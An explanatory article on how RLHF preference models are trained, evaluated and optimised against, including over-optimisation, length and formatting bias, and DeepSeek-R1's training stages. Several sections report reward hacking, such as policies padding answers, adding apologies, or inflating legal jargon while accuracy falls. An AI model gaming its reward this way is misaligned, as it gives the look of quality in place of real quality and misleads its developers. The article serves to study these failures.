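Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score and instead trains a policy whose answers should win at least half of their comparisons against any other policy's answers. In the cycle of brief, warm and thorough replies, the trained policy would give each kind a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's worst case is about *s*/2, the best that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person.

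All of these still give a patient and a doctor the same mixture of answers. A personal preference model would instead estimate each user's tastes from a handful of choices, using patterns learned from other users. This is still difficult. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests predictions of individual users' preferences, the best model, Google's Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every subject area. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that chatbots with user accounts can already use custom instructions and stored memories, and looks for guarantees that hold for many overlapping groups at once. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

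There is a simpler remedy when the prompt shows who is asking. The preference model's input includes the prompt, so the model can learn to score the technical answer higher when the user writes "I'm a haematologist", if the training data contains enough such prompts.

### How well preference models predict people

Disagreement between raters limits how accurate any preference model can be. In the summarisation data, two raters agree 72% of the time, so even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single rater at most about 83% of the time.

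Stiennon and colleagues' larger preference model agreed with labellers almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.5% against 66.9%) on news summaries, a kind of text it had not trained on. It was also clearly biased towards longer summaries. When labellers made small improvements to summaries, the model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as other people preferred it (84.1%). But when the improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

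Later models score much higher on the standard benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), which tests chat, reasoning and safety. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists five leading open models with scores between 83.2% and 95.0%. Scores can be this high because many of the pairs include a plainly wrong answer, such as code with a bug, so raters have little to disagree about.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. In most of its tests, the preference model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing is right 25% of the time. The table shows the top dedicated scoring model in the paper's results and two general chat models that acted as judges.

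| Model | Factual accuracy | Exact instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Staying on topic | Average of all six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 76.5 |

The sixth test checks whether a model treats equally correct answers alike. Malik and colleagues chose tests with a right answer, and for factual accuracy two language models decided which answer was right. The results show how well preference models recognise correct, safe and relevant answers, but not how well they judge matters of taste. A high score also doesn't ensure good training, since *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top preference models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results after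 RLHF.

Predicting real people's choices is harder. *DualEval* (2026) tested two preference models on pairs of answers where a person had picked a clear winner. The developers' own model identified the winner for 87.5% of mathematics prompts, 73.9% of coding prompts and 74.2% of general prompts. A publicly available model did so for 70.8%, 57.3% and 59.6%. Both did best on mathematics, where people and models can most easily agree on what is right.

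The weakest results come from creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark first released in October 2025 that tests taste separately from correctness. The researchers had 20 language models write stories, poems, speeches and other pieces, and removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators rated the rest for creativity, style and emotional effect. From these, they kept 1,800 pairs in which at least two of three annotators preferred the same piece and the two did not differ greatly in length.

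Four conventional preference models, which output only a score, picked the favoured piece 52.7% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. Ying and colleagues compare this with 95% on RewardBench, a fall of about 42 points. This somewhat overstates the fall, because 95% is roughly the best score on RewardBench, while 52.7% is an average over four models, one of them built for mathematics. Even the best of the four reached only 62.6% in English and 55.6% in Chinese. Two of the models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error, but leaving one out would raise the average only to 53.5%.

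The researchers also tested three generative preference models, which write out their reasoning before they choose. One reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, so writing out the reasoning does not by itself explain the first model's higher scores. General chat models averaged 53.9%, and those with extra reasoning did no better than the rest. The researchers matched the pieces only loosely for length. In English, the favoured pieces averaged 1,450 words and the others 840.

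Training on more suitable data seems to help. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, tested whether models could pick the preferred story out of four. The best existing model, GPT-4o, did so 66.3% of the time, and the best conventional preference model 49.7%. An 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories reached 75.0%. General preference models may do badly on stories partly because they were trained on too few comparisons of good writing.

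These results fit poorly with the usual argument for RLHF. Vendors recommend human feedback for qualities that no rule can capture, but preference models are most reliable where a rule-based check would often work too. These models can still be useful for everyday requests, where people mostly want an answer that is clear, relevant and free of obvious mistakes.

### When the rater is a language model

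Human comparisons are expensive. The OpenAI summaries took thousands of hours of labelling, and a chatbot has to handle far more kinds of request. Many developers now have a language model choose between the two answers, which is called AI feedback or RLAIF. The rest of the procedure stays the same, including the Bradley-Terry loss. *RLHS* cites two earlier studies, from 2022 and 2023, as evidence that AI feedback gives similar results to human feedback.

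Preference data may involve little direct comparison by people, as the story data shows. Xia and colleagues describe their 100,000 training pairs as capturing "diverse, real-world human preferences". About 6,000 pairs treat the story with more readers as the better one. Roughly 30,000 pair a human story with a version that a language model rewrote to make it worse, and 10,000 pair two machine-written continuations, one of them written with the human original as a guide. For the rest, about half of the total, a language model picked the winner. People compared the training stories side by side only in spot checks of a few dozen pairs. For the benchmark, four language models voted on the rankings. People then verified the results, and ranked the stories themselves when the models strongly disagreed.

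People still influence such data, but less directly. They write the instructions for the judging model, and their preferences probably shaped that model's training. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of the method, a language model judges answers against a written list of principles. Halpern and colleagues observe that this moves disagreement from the answers to the principles, because somebody has to choose the principles and decide what to do when they conflict.

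A preference model trained on AI feedback will also learn the AI judge's mistakes. That may matter little when the judge is reliable, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was on the mathematics questions in RewardBench 2. But chat models agreed with trained annotators on creative writing only 53.9% of the time, so their labels for it would be close to random.

If the preference model in a comparison of RLHF and RLVR was trained mainly on a language model's choices, the experiment compares a learned judgement with an automatic check. Its result is then only indirect evidence about the value of human feedback.

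## Training the model against the preference score, and how that goes wrong

RLHF looks for the policy *π* with the highest average preference score after the KL penalty. For a single answer, the score minus the penalty is

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × ln(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*))

An answer that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the starting model *π*₀ has a penalty of 2.3 × *β*, because ln 10 is about 2.3. Individual answers can have a negative penalty, but the average over all the policy's answers is never below zero.

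Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the text the preference model was trained on.

### One PPO update

Liu, Shi and Sun describe proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as the dominant algorithm in early large-scale RLHF, including InstructGPT. PPO uses four models: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model, the preference model, and a value model that predicts how much reward is still to come.

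An update starts with the policy answering a batch of prompts. The preference model gives each complete answer one score, which becomes a reward for the last token. The algorithm also compares each token's probability under the policy with its probability under the frozen copy, and applies the KL penalty to each token.

Each answer gets a single score at the end, so training uses the value model to estimate which parts earned it. Suppose the value model predicts a final reward of 0.8 before a sentence and 1.3 after it. The sentence raised the predicted reward, so its tokens get a positive advantage and become more probable. Clipping keeps these changes small. Once a token's probability has moved by a set proportion, often 20%, the current batch stops pushing it further in that direction. The value model's predictions are then adjusted towards the actual rewards, and the policy writes new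 answers.

All this takes a lot of computation. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter summariser, with a value model and a preference model of the same size. PPO can also be hard to tune. DeepSeek reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on mathematics with a common default setting, but almost as well after tuning (supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, *Nature*, 2025).

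### The best policy under the penalty

PPO only approximates the best policy, but a short calculation gives it exactly. For a given prompt, define

*π**(*y*|*x*) = *π*₀(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / *β*) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* × ln(*π**(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*)) + *β* × ln *Z*(*x*)

Putting this into the objective cancels *π*₀ and leaves

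*β* × ln *Z*(*x*) − *β* × KL(*π*, *π**)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL term is never below zero, and is zero only when *π* equals *π**. So the best policy is *π**, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/*β*) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The formula has the same form as for a verifier, except that a preference model can give every answer its own factor.

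For example, two answers might have starting probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 and scores of 2.0 and 0.5. With *β* = 1, the first answer's weight is 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48 and the second's is 0.8 × 1.65 = 1.32, so the first answer's probability rises from 20% to 53%. With *β* = 0.5, it rises to 83%.

The best policy gives the worse answer 47% of the time because giving the better answer more often would add more to the penalty than to the average score. At *β* = 1, the unchanged model scores 0.80 on average, with no penalty. Always giving the better answer scores 2.0, but the penalty is ln 5 = 1.61, which leaves 0.39. Giving it 53% of the time scores 1.29 on average, and the penalty of 0.26 leaves 1.03.

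*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used the rearranged equation to remove the separate preference model. It scores each answer as *β* × ln(*π*/*π*₀), leaving out the term with *Z* because that term is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels when they are compared. DPO puts this score into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on people's choices, without sampling new answers or running reinforcement learning.

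If the preference model overrates an answer by one point, the formula multiplies that answer's odds relative to the others by 2.7 at *β* = 1 and by about 22,000 at *β* = 0.1.

### Over-optimisation

A preference model can be right about most answers and still overrate a few rare ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the starting model gives them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The score is 60% true quality and 40% some irrelevant feature. Suppose only the third answer has that feature, so the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The best policy then changes with *β* as follows:

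| Penalty weight *β* | Good answer | Fair answer | Overrated answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Light training helps because the score correctly ranks the two common answers. As the penalty weakens, the model comes to give mostly the third answer. The score keeps rising while quality falls below where it started, a problem called over-optimisation.

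Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers against an early version of their preference model with different values of *β*, and asked human labellers to compare the results with the Reddit posters' own summaries. As the optimisation got stronger, the summaries improved at first and then got worse. At the strongest setting, the preference model tended to give higher scores to summaries the labellers liked less.

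Measuring the whole curve this way would take a huge number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a large preference model, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a policy against a smaller model's score and treated the gold model's score as the true quality.

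For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × ln *d*), with *d* = √KL(*π*, *π*₀)

The gold score starts at zero, peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1) and then falls. Larger preference models had about the same *a* and a smaller *b*, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data helped too, although preference models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. A policy five times as large gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point.

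At any given distance from the starting model, policies trained with a KL penalty had no better gold scores than policies trained without one. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much as stopping it by hand would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, but it makes sense, because the penalty limits how far the policy moves whether it is really improving or exploiting mistakes in the preference score.

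The experiment also leaves out labelling mistakes. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, while real labellers sometimes pick an answer that only looks good. Over-optimisation against human choices could therefore be worse than it was in this experiment.

Later work has mostly refined these findings. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons, *M*. In their theory, the possible gain grows roughly as √min(ln *M*, KL), where KL measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model. KL should therefore grow only as fast as ln *M*, because a policy that moves further risks exploiting errors in the preference score.

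Extra data therefore helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln *M* by only 40%. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, √ln *M* fitted the peak gain very well, plain ln *M* almost as well (R² of 0.992 and 0.990 for the smallest preference model), and √*M* much worse (0.803). Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected from a fixed set of answers instead of training a policy, and they used no human labels.

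Developers can also collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the preference model. Gao and colleagues expected this to help. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) confirmed that it did in simulations with a gold model, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds.

Over-optimisation also occurs with methods other than PPO. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it in RLHF, in DPO and in systems that pick the highest-scoring of many answers. The rise and fall isn't inevitable, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is always too high by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly. The harm comes from errors that favour particular kinds of answer.

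Such an error can be very simple. In a case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the preference model had learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies, and the policy produced more and more of them until training collapsed. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a more serious example from training on legal questions with a proxy reward. Accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. Yet the answers looked more like a lawyer's work, with more citations, more legal jargon and an average of 86 more words.

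### DeepSeek's helpfulness score

DeepSeek ran into this problem while building one of the best-known reasoning models. For everyday requests, the company trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. Its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. Because the judgements came from an AI, the case is only indirect evidence about human judgement.

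When DeepSeek trained against this model, the helpfulness score rose while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. The *Nature* supplement charts both over about 700 steps. The axis for the share of problems solved runs only from 28% to 36%, so the fall was probably at most about eight percentage points. DeepSeek attributes the fall to biases in the helpfulness model, though some of it could come from shifting the training towards everyday requests. The chart doesn't show whether people liked the answers to those requests less.

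DeepSeek's solution was to use the preference score sparingly. The final stage of reinforcement learning for *DeepSeek-R1* lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added preference rewards only in the last 400. For mathematics, code and logic, it used no learned reward because it had found that such rewards were easy to exploit in long training runs and took substantial resources to retrain.

### Longer answers and more formatting

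Length is probably the most familiar of these biases. People often prefer a longer answer because it contains more, and a preference model can easily learn to score longer answers higher in general.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of RLHF's gain came from answer length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three kinds of request. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens for general questions, from 203 to 257 for technical questions, and from 59 to 94 in conversations.

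They then grouped answers from before and after training into 20-token ranges of length and compared the scores within each range. If RLHF had improved the content, the scores should have risen there too. Only 2% of the rise in score remained for general questions, compared with 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions, where the answers were already near the maximum length and had little room to grow.

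Singhal and colleagues also replaced the preference model with a rule that looked only at length:

*r*(*y*) = 1 − |length of *y* / target length − 1|

The target was 156 tokens for general questions, 250 for technical ones and 120 for conversations. This is pure reinforcement learning of the crudest kind, since the reward takes no account of what the answer says. A panel of LLM judges compared the results with the answers from before training:

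| Request | Wins after RLHF | Wins with the length rule | Wins for the longest of eight untrained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Conversations | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length rule did about as well as RLHF. The judges' bias toward long answers can't fully explain this, because picking the longest of eight answers did worse in two of the three settings, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the model trained on the rule. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty blocked simple padding such as repetition, so adding detail became the easiest way to reach the target. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% for general questions and 51% for conversations.

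These preference models were weak by current standards, and the one for general questions predicted people's choices only 61.5% of the time. OpenAI's summarisation project got a better result from better data. People preferred its model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, and about 65% of the time after Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length.

The problem persists in stronger models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary preference training with GRPO doubled the average length of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343.

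The preference model may not be the only cause of longer answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) shows that GRPO can also favour longer answers when they are wrong. The algorithm divides an answer's advantage by its number of tokens, so an advantage of −1 becomes −0.01 per token in a 100-token answer but only −0.0025 in a 400-token one. This happens with any source of reward, including a verifier. PPO may have the opposite effect. DeepSeek notes that PPO's KL penalty adds up over the tokens, which can limit length.

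A policy can also use formatting to raise its preference score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies preference models that respond to paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, all of which a policy can add without changing what the answer says.

### How well the remedies work

To reduce the preference models' bias towards longer answers, Singhal and colleagues balanced the training pairs so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. This removed the link between length and score in two of their three settings, but lowered the models' accuracy by seven to nine points in all three. For general questions, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above guessing, which suggests that the original model had learned little apart from length. Another change to the training data roughly halved the link for general questions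 without reducing accuracy.

They also tried to control length during PPO. The table gives the average number of tokens and how often the judges preferred the resulting answers to those from standard PPO.

| Training | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 100 tokens, 42% | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230 tokens, 50% | 257 tokens, 50% | 94 tokens, 50% |
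| KL penalty three times as heavy | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Rescaled scores | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |
| Deduction for length | training failed | training failed | 72 tokens, 44% |

Rescaling the scores worked well for general questions, where it cut answer length by almost half with little downside. No method worked in all three settings, and every successful run still produced longer answers than the starting model.

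Newer methods handle length better. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* rescales the rewards within each group of answers so that extra length no longer raises them. After this training, Qwen3-8B's answers averaged 1,178 tokens, almost the same as before, while its Arena-Hard score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. The gain didn't depend on longer answers, but an LLM judge awards the score, so it doesn't prove that people would agree. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains a small model to estimate how the reward model's score depends on length and corrects for it, which improved results with DPO and with picking the best of several answers.

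Removing one bias can create another. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found some form of length bias in every preference model it tested. Some recent models, whose developers had selected the training data to avoid rewarding wordiness, had the opposite bias and scored short wrong answers above correct ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixing a single bias redirects the optimisation towards others. This fits DeepSeek's experience, where the policy still found a flaw to exploit in the helpfulness score after the company had balanced its 66,000 pairs for length.

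Larger preference models and more comparisons delay the peak in quality, as the gold-model experiments show, but they don't remove it. Developers therefore have to stop training early, which works if they can tell when quality has begun to fall. They can't tell from the preference score, because it is still rising. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends checking the model against fresh human judgements and tests not used in training. DeepSeek noticed its problem on programming contests, where running the code shows whether an answer works. No such test exists for advice or fiction, so developers have to keep paying people to judge the answers.

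### Are rules any easier to exploit?

In standard RLHF, people choose between answers before the policy is trained, and a preference model trained on those choices scores the policy's new answers. People don't read each new answer, so there is no one to object when the policy starts apologising in every reply. TELUS Digital's claim that human feedback can prevent a model from exploiting loopholes would be plausible if people did read each answer during training.

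The company has a better case if the alternative is a crude text metric. Stiennon and colleagues generated many summaries of each post and picked the one with the highest ROUGE score, which measures word overlap. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they picked by preference score. ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved. Its ranking matched labellers' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised model, but only about 50% of the time on summaries from the model trained with human feedback.

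A good verifier is harder to exploit than a preference score, because a wrong number can't pass a comparison with the right one by being longer or more polite. Rules that check form are weaker, as the five empty paragraphs about a pen showed, but their loopholes are often easy to find and close. The first format reward for *Ring-Zero* (2026), a trillion-parameter reasoning model, required only an opening tag around the reasoning. Answers quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. The developers read the raw text, saw that the model was adding rubbish at the end, and stopped it with a stricter rule.

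Because a preference model has no line of code to correct, its developers have to work out which feature it overrates, collect comparisons that show the mistake, retrain the model and then check for new biases. Repeated retraining on fresh comparisons is the version of RLHF closest to what TELUS Digital describes, since people see what the policy has started doing. This retraining reduces over-optimisation but did not eliminate the problem in the simulations.

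## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released two models that look like a ready-made test of TELUS Digital's claim. Both were built from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only by reinforcement learning with automatic checks. For R1 it added example answers and, near the end, a reward based on preferences. R1 was far better at everyday requests, though R1-Zero was competitive in mathematics and science. DeepSeek also published scores for three versions between the base model and R1, which help to separate the causes of these differences.

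### Training R1-Zero

R1-Zero's reward had two parts with equal weight. The accuracy reward came from a verifier. The model received the format reward for putting its reasoning between a pair of tags before the answer. DeepSeek wanted to see what the rewards alone would produce, so it instructed the model to reason before answering but not how to reason.

Each training step used GRPO on 32 questions, with 16 answers to each. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* reported a final accuracy of 71.0%, which many articles still repeat. The average human contestant gets 37.8%. Accuracy and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

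The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The model was not directly rewarded for checking its work, but answers in which it did so were presumably right more often, so training made checking more probable.

This only works if the base model sometimes gets the answer right, as Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, points out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. DeepSeek's early attempts with two much smaller models failed for a related reason, and their answers became longer and more repetitive but no more accurate.

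The base model also makes it harder to call R1-Zero's training "pure" reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did not deliberately train V3-Base on other models' answers, but found that some web pages in its training text contained many answers from OpenAI's models. OpenAI had trained those models with RLHF, so a little human preference data may have reached R1-Zero indirectly.

To rule out the possibility that the model had learned its reasoning from another reasoning model's outputs, DeepSeek repeated the training on Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The method is therefore unlikely to depend on imitating another reasoning model, though Qwen2-Math's training data may still have included ordinary chatbot answers.

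### Accurate answers that are hard to use

R1-Zero's answers were often hard to read. The model sometimes switched between English and Chinese within an answer, probably because V3-Base had learned mostly from text in those languages. After reasoning for pages about a mathematics problem, it gave the user only the result. R1-Zero was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its training had not covered.

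R1-Zero's training seems to have damaged its ability to follow instructions. On IFEval, which tests instructions such as writing three paragraphs without commas, V3-Base scored 58.6 and R1-Zero scored 46.6.

DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, is a useful comparison because DeepSeek built it from the same base in a more conventional way, with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning that drew on preference data. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives scores for both models. R1-Zero was well ahead on AIME (77.9 against 39.2) and on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions (75.8 against 59.1). DeepSeek-V3 was even further ahead on AlpacaEval 2 (70.0 against 24.7) and Arena-Hard (85.5 against 53.6).

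These figures suggest that TELUS Digital is right about fit and wrong about accuracy. But DeepSeek-V3 does not reason at length before it answers, and that alone could explain why it solves fewer hard problems. Its better chat scores could come from the example answers in its training rather than the preference data.

R1-Zero's chat scores may also understate the quality of its full answers. To limit bias towards length, DeepSeek showed the judge only the final part of each answer, without the reasoning. If R1-Zero gave bare results for other requests, as it did for mathematics, the judge often compared them with full explanations. Most users would probably also have objected to getting a bare result.

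### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages and calls the intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

| Version | Starting model | Training | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev1 | V3-Base | Imitation of a few thousand worked solutions | None |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | Reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science and logic | Automatic checks and a rule about language |
| Dev3 | V3-Base again | Imitation of about 800,000 answers | None |
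| R1 | Dev3 | Reinforcement learning on the same kinds of problem, with everyday requests added for the last 400 of 1,700 steps | Automatic checks and the language rule, with preference and safety models added for the last 400 steps |

DeepSeek made the examples for Dev1 from R1-Zero's answers. It sampled several answers to each of a few thousand problems and kept the correct, readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, and a language model rewrote the rest using their versions as a guide. DeepSeek-V3 translated mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question and wrote out a solution where R1-Zero had given only a result. People then checked the rewritten examples.

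DeepSeek says it made this choice for the product, because users like reasoning that reads as if a person were thinking aloud. R1 therefore writes "I" where R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. DeepSeek admits that this style may lead people to trust the model more than they should, and says the vivid reasoning mainly reflects how the company designed it and is not a sign of humanlike intelligence.

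For Dev2, the company returned to reinforcement learning, with about 80,000 problems that a program could check. It added a reward to keep the reasoning in one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

If an English question leads to 400 words of reasoning, 60 of them Chinese, the reward is 340/400 = 0.85. DeepSeek added this number to the other rewards.

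The rule also affects groups of answers that are all correct and so get the same accuracy reward. Suppose four correct answers have language rewards of 1.00, 1.00, 0.98 and 0.98 and are otherwise equal. The average is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. A difference of two words in a hundred then counts as much in the update as the difference between right and wrong does in a group where half the answers are correct.

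DeepSeek tested the rule on a 7-billion-parameter model that also tended to mix languages. Without the rule, the mixing got worse as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, accuracy in mathematics was about the same, and coding got slightly worse. DeepSeek kept the rule anyway because people find the output more readable. Mixed languages are a clear failure of fit. People decided that the rule against them was worth having, but a program could enforce it by counting words, so nobody had to compare answers.

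For Dev3, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base instead of continuing from Dev2, and trained it on a much larger set of examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems with answers sampled from Dev2. DeepSeek kept only the correct answers, and removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code in the reasoning. Another 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and software work, and many of these came from DeepSeek-V3's training data.

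The last stage was again reinforcement learning. On everyday requests, the helpfulness model scored only the part of the answer meant for the user. On risky requests, a separate safety model scored the whole answer, including the reasoning. The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers individually labelled safe or unsafe.

### What each stage changed

The table gives DeepSeek's results for seven of its tests. CNMO is China's national mathematics olympiad for secondary schools, and SimpleQA is a set of questions about obscure facts.

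| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| SimpleQA | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |

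Reinforcement learning took place in two stages, from Dev1 to Dev2 and from Dev3 to R1. The first stage used only rule-based rewards and raised accuracy by 15 points on AIME, 16 on CNMO and 10 on SimpleQA. It did little to improve open-ended answers. AlpacaEval 2 rose from 50.1 to 55.8, while Arena-Hard fell from 77.0 to 73.2.

In the last stage, by contrast, AlpacaEval 2 rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and Arena-Hard from 75.6 to 92.3, but AIME, GPQA and CNMO each gained less than two points. DeepSeek attributes the small gains in mathematics to how much the model had already trained on such problems, which is plausible.

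This is the best evidence in the DeepSeek papers that a preference reward improves the fit of an answer. Rule-based training had hardly changed the chat scores in the earlier stage, so the jump probably came mostly from the final 400 steps of the last stage, not the first 1,300. But the model began to practise on everyday requests at the start of those 400 steps, just as it began to receive preference rewards. Some of the improvement might have come from practising on such requests with any sensible reward.

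A smaller but still impressive improvement came without any reward. Dev1 was trained only to imitate a few thousand worked solutions, but it scored about 25 points more than R1-Zero on AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, and 23 more on Arena-Hard, which is 60% of the gap there between R1-Zero and the finished R1. Much of what R1-Zero lacked was apparently basic presentation, such as explaining the result in one language, which imitation teaches quickly.

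DeepSeek gives supervised fine-tuning most of the credit for open-ended tasks. In the *Nature* supplement, it calls fine-tuning crucial where a reliable reward is hard to define, as in creative writing, and warns that relying only on reinforcement learning for such tasks invites reward hacking. But its own results suggest a larger role for reinforcement learning. Dev3, which was fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, scored only 6 points higher than Dev2 on AlpacaEval 2, while the last stage, which used reinforcement learning, added 25. The preference reward may have worked so well in 400 steps only because the examples had prepared the model for it.

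### Where R1-Zero kept its lead

R1-Zero scored higher than R1 on GPQA (75.8 against 71.5) and CNMO (88.1 against 78.8), and DeepSeek reports both differences as statistically significant. R1-Zero and R1 scored about the same on SimpleQA (30.3 and 30.1). R1 scored higher on AIME (79.8 against 77.9), a difference of about half a problem out of 30.

The SimpleQA result is surprising because R1-Zero had no training on questions of that kind. V3-Base answered 20.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and DeepSeek-V3 answered 24.9%. Reasoning at length may help a model retrieve or check facts it has already learned, although DeepSeek did not test this explanation.

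R1-Zero and R1 also scored about the same on an outside test. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of puzzles meant to require adapting to new problems instead of remembering old ones. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports scores of 14% for R1-Zero and 15% for R1. R1 used about 6,000 tokens per puzzle, compared with 11,000 for R1-Zero, so it cost roughly half as much to run.

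ARC Prize also saw little or no incoherence in R1-Zero's reasoning on these puzzles. It concluded that models need example answers to reason across a wider range of subjects, but not to reason accurately and readably where answers are easy to check. One set of puzzles is too little evidence for the claim about readability, especially since DeepSeek had found R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read on DeepSeek's own problems. R1-Zero's poor results on chat and instructions are consistent with the claim about a wider range of subjects.

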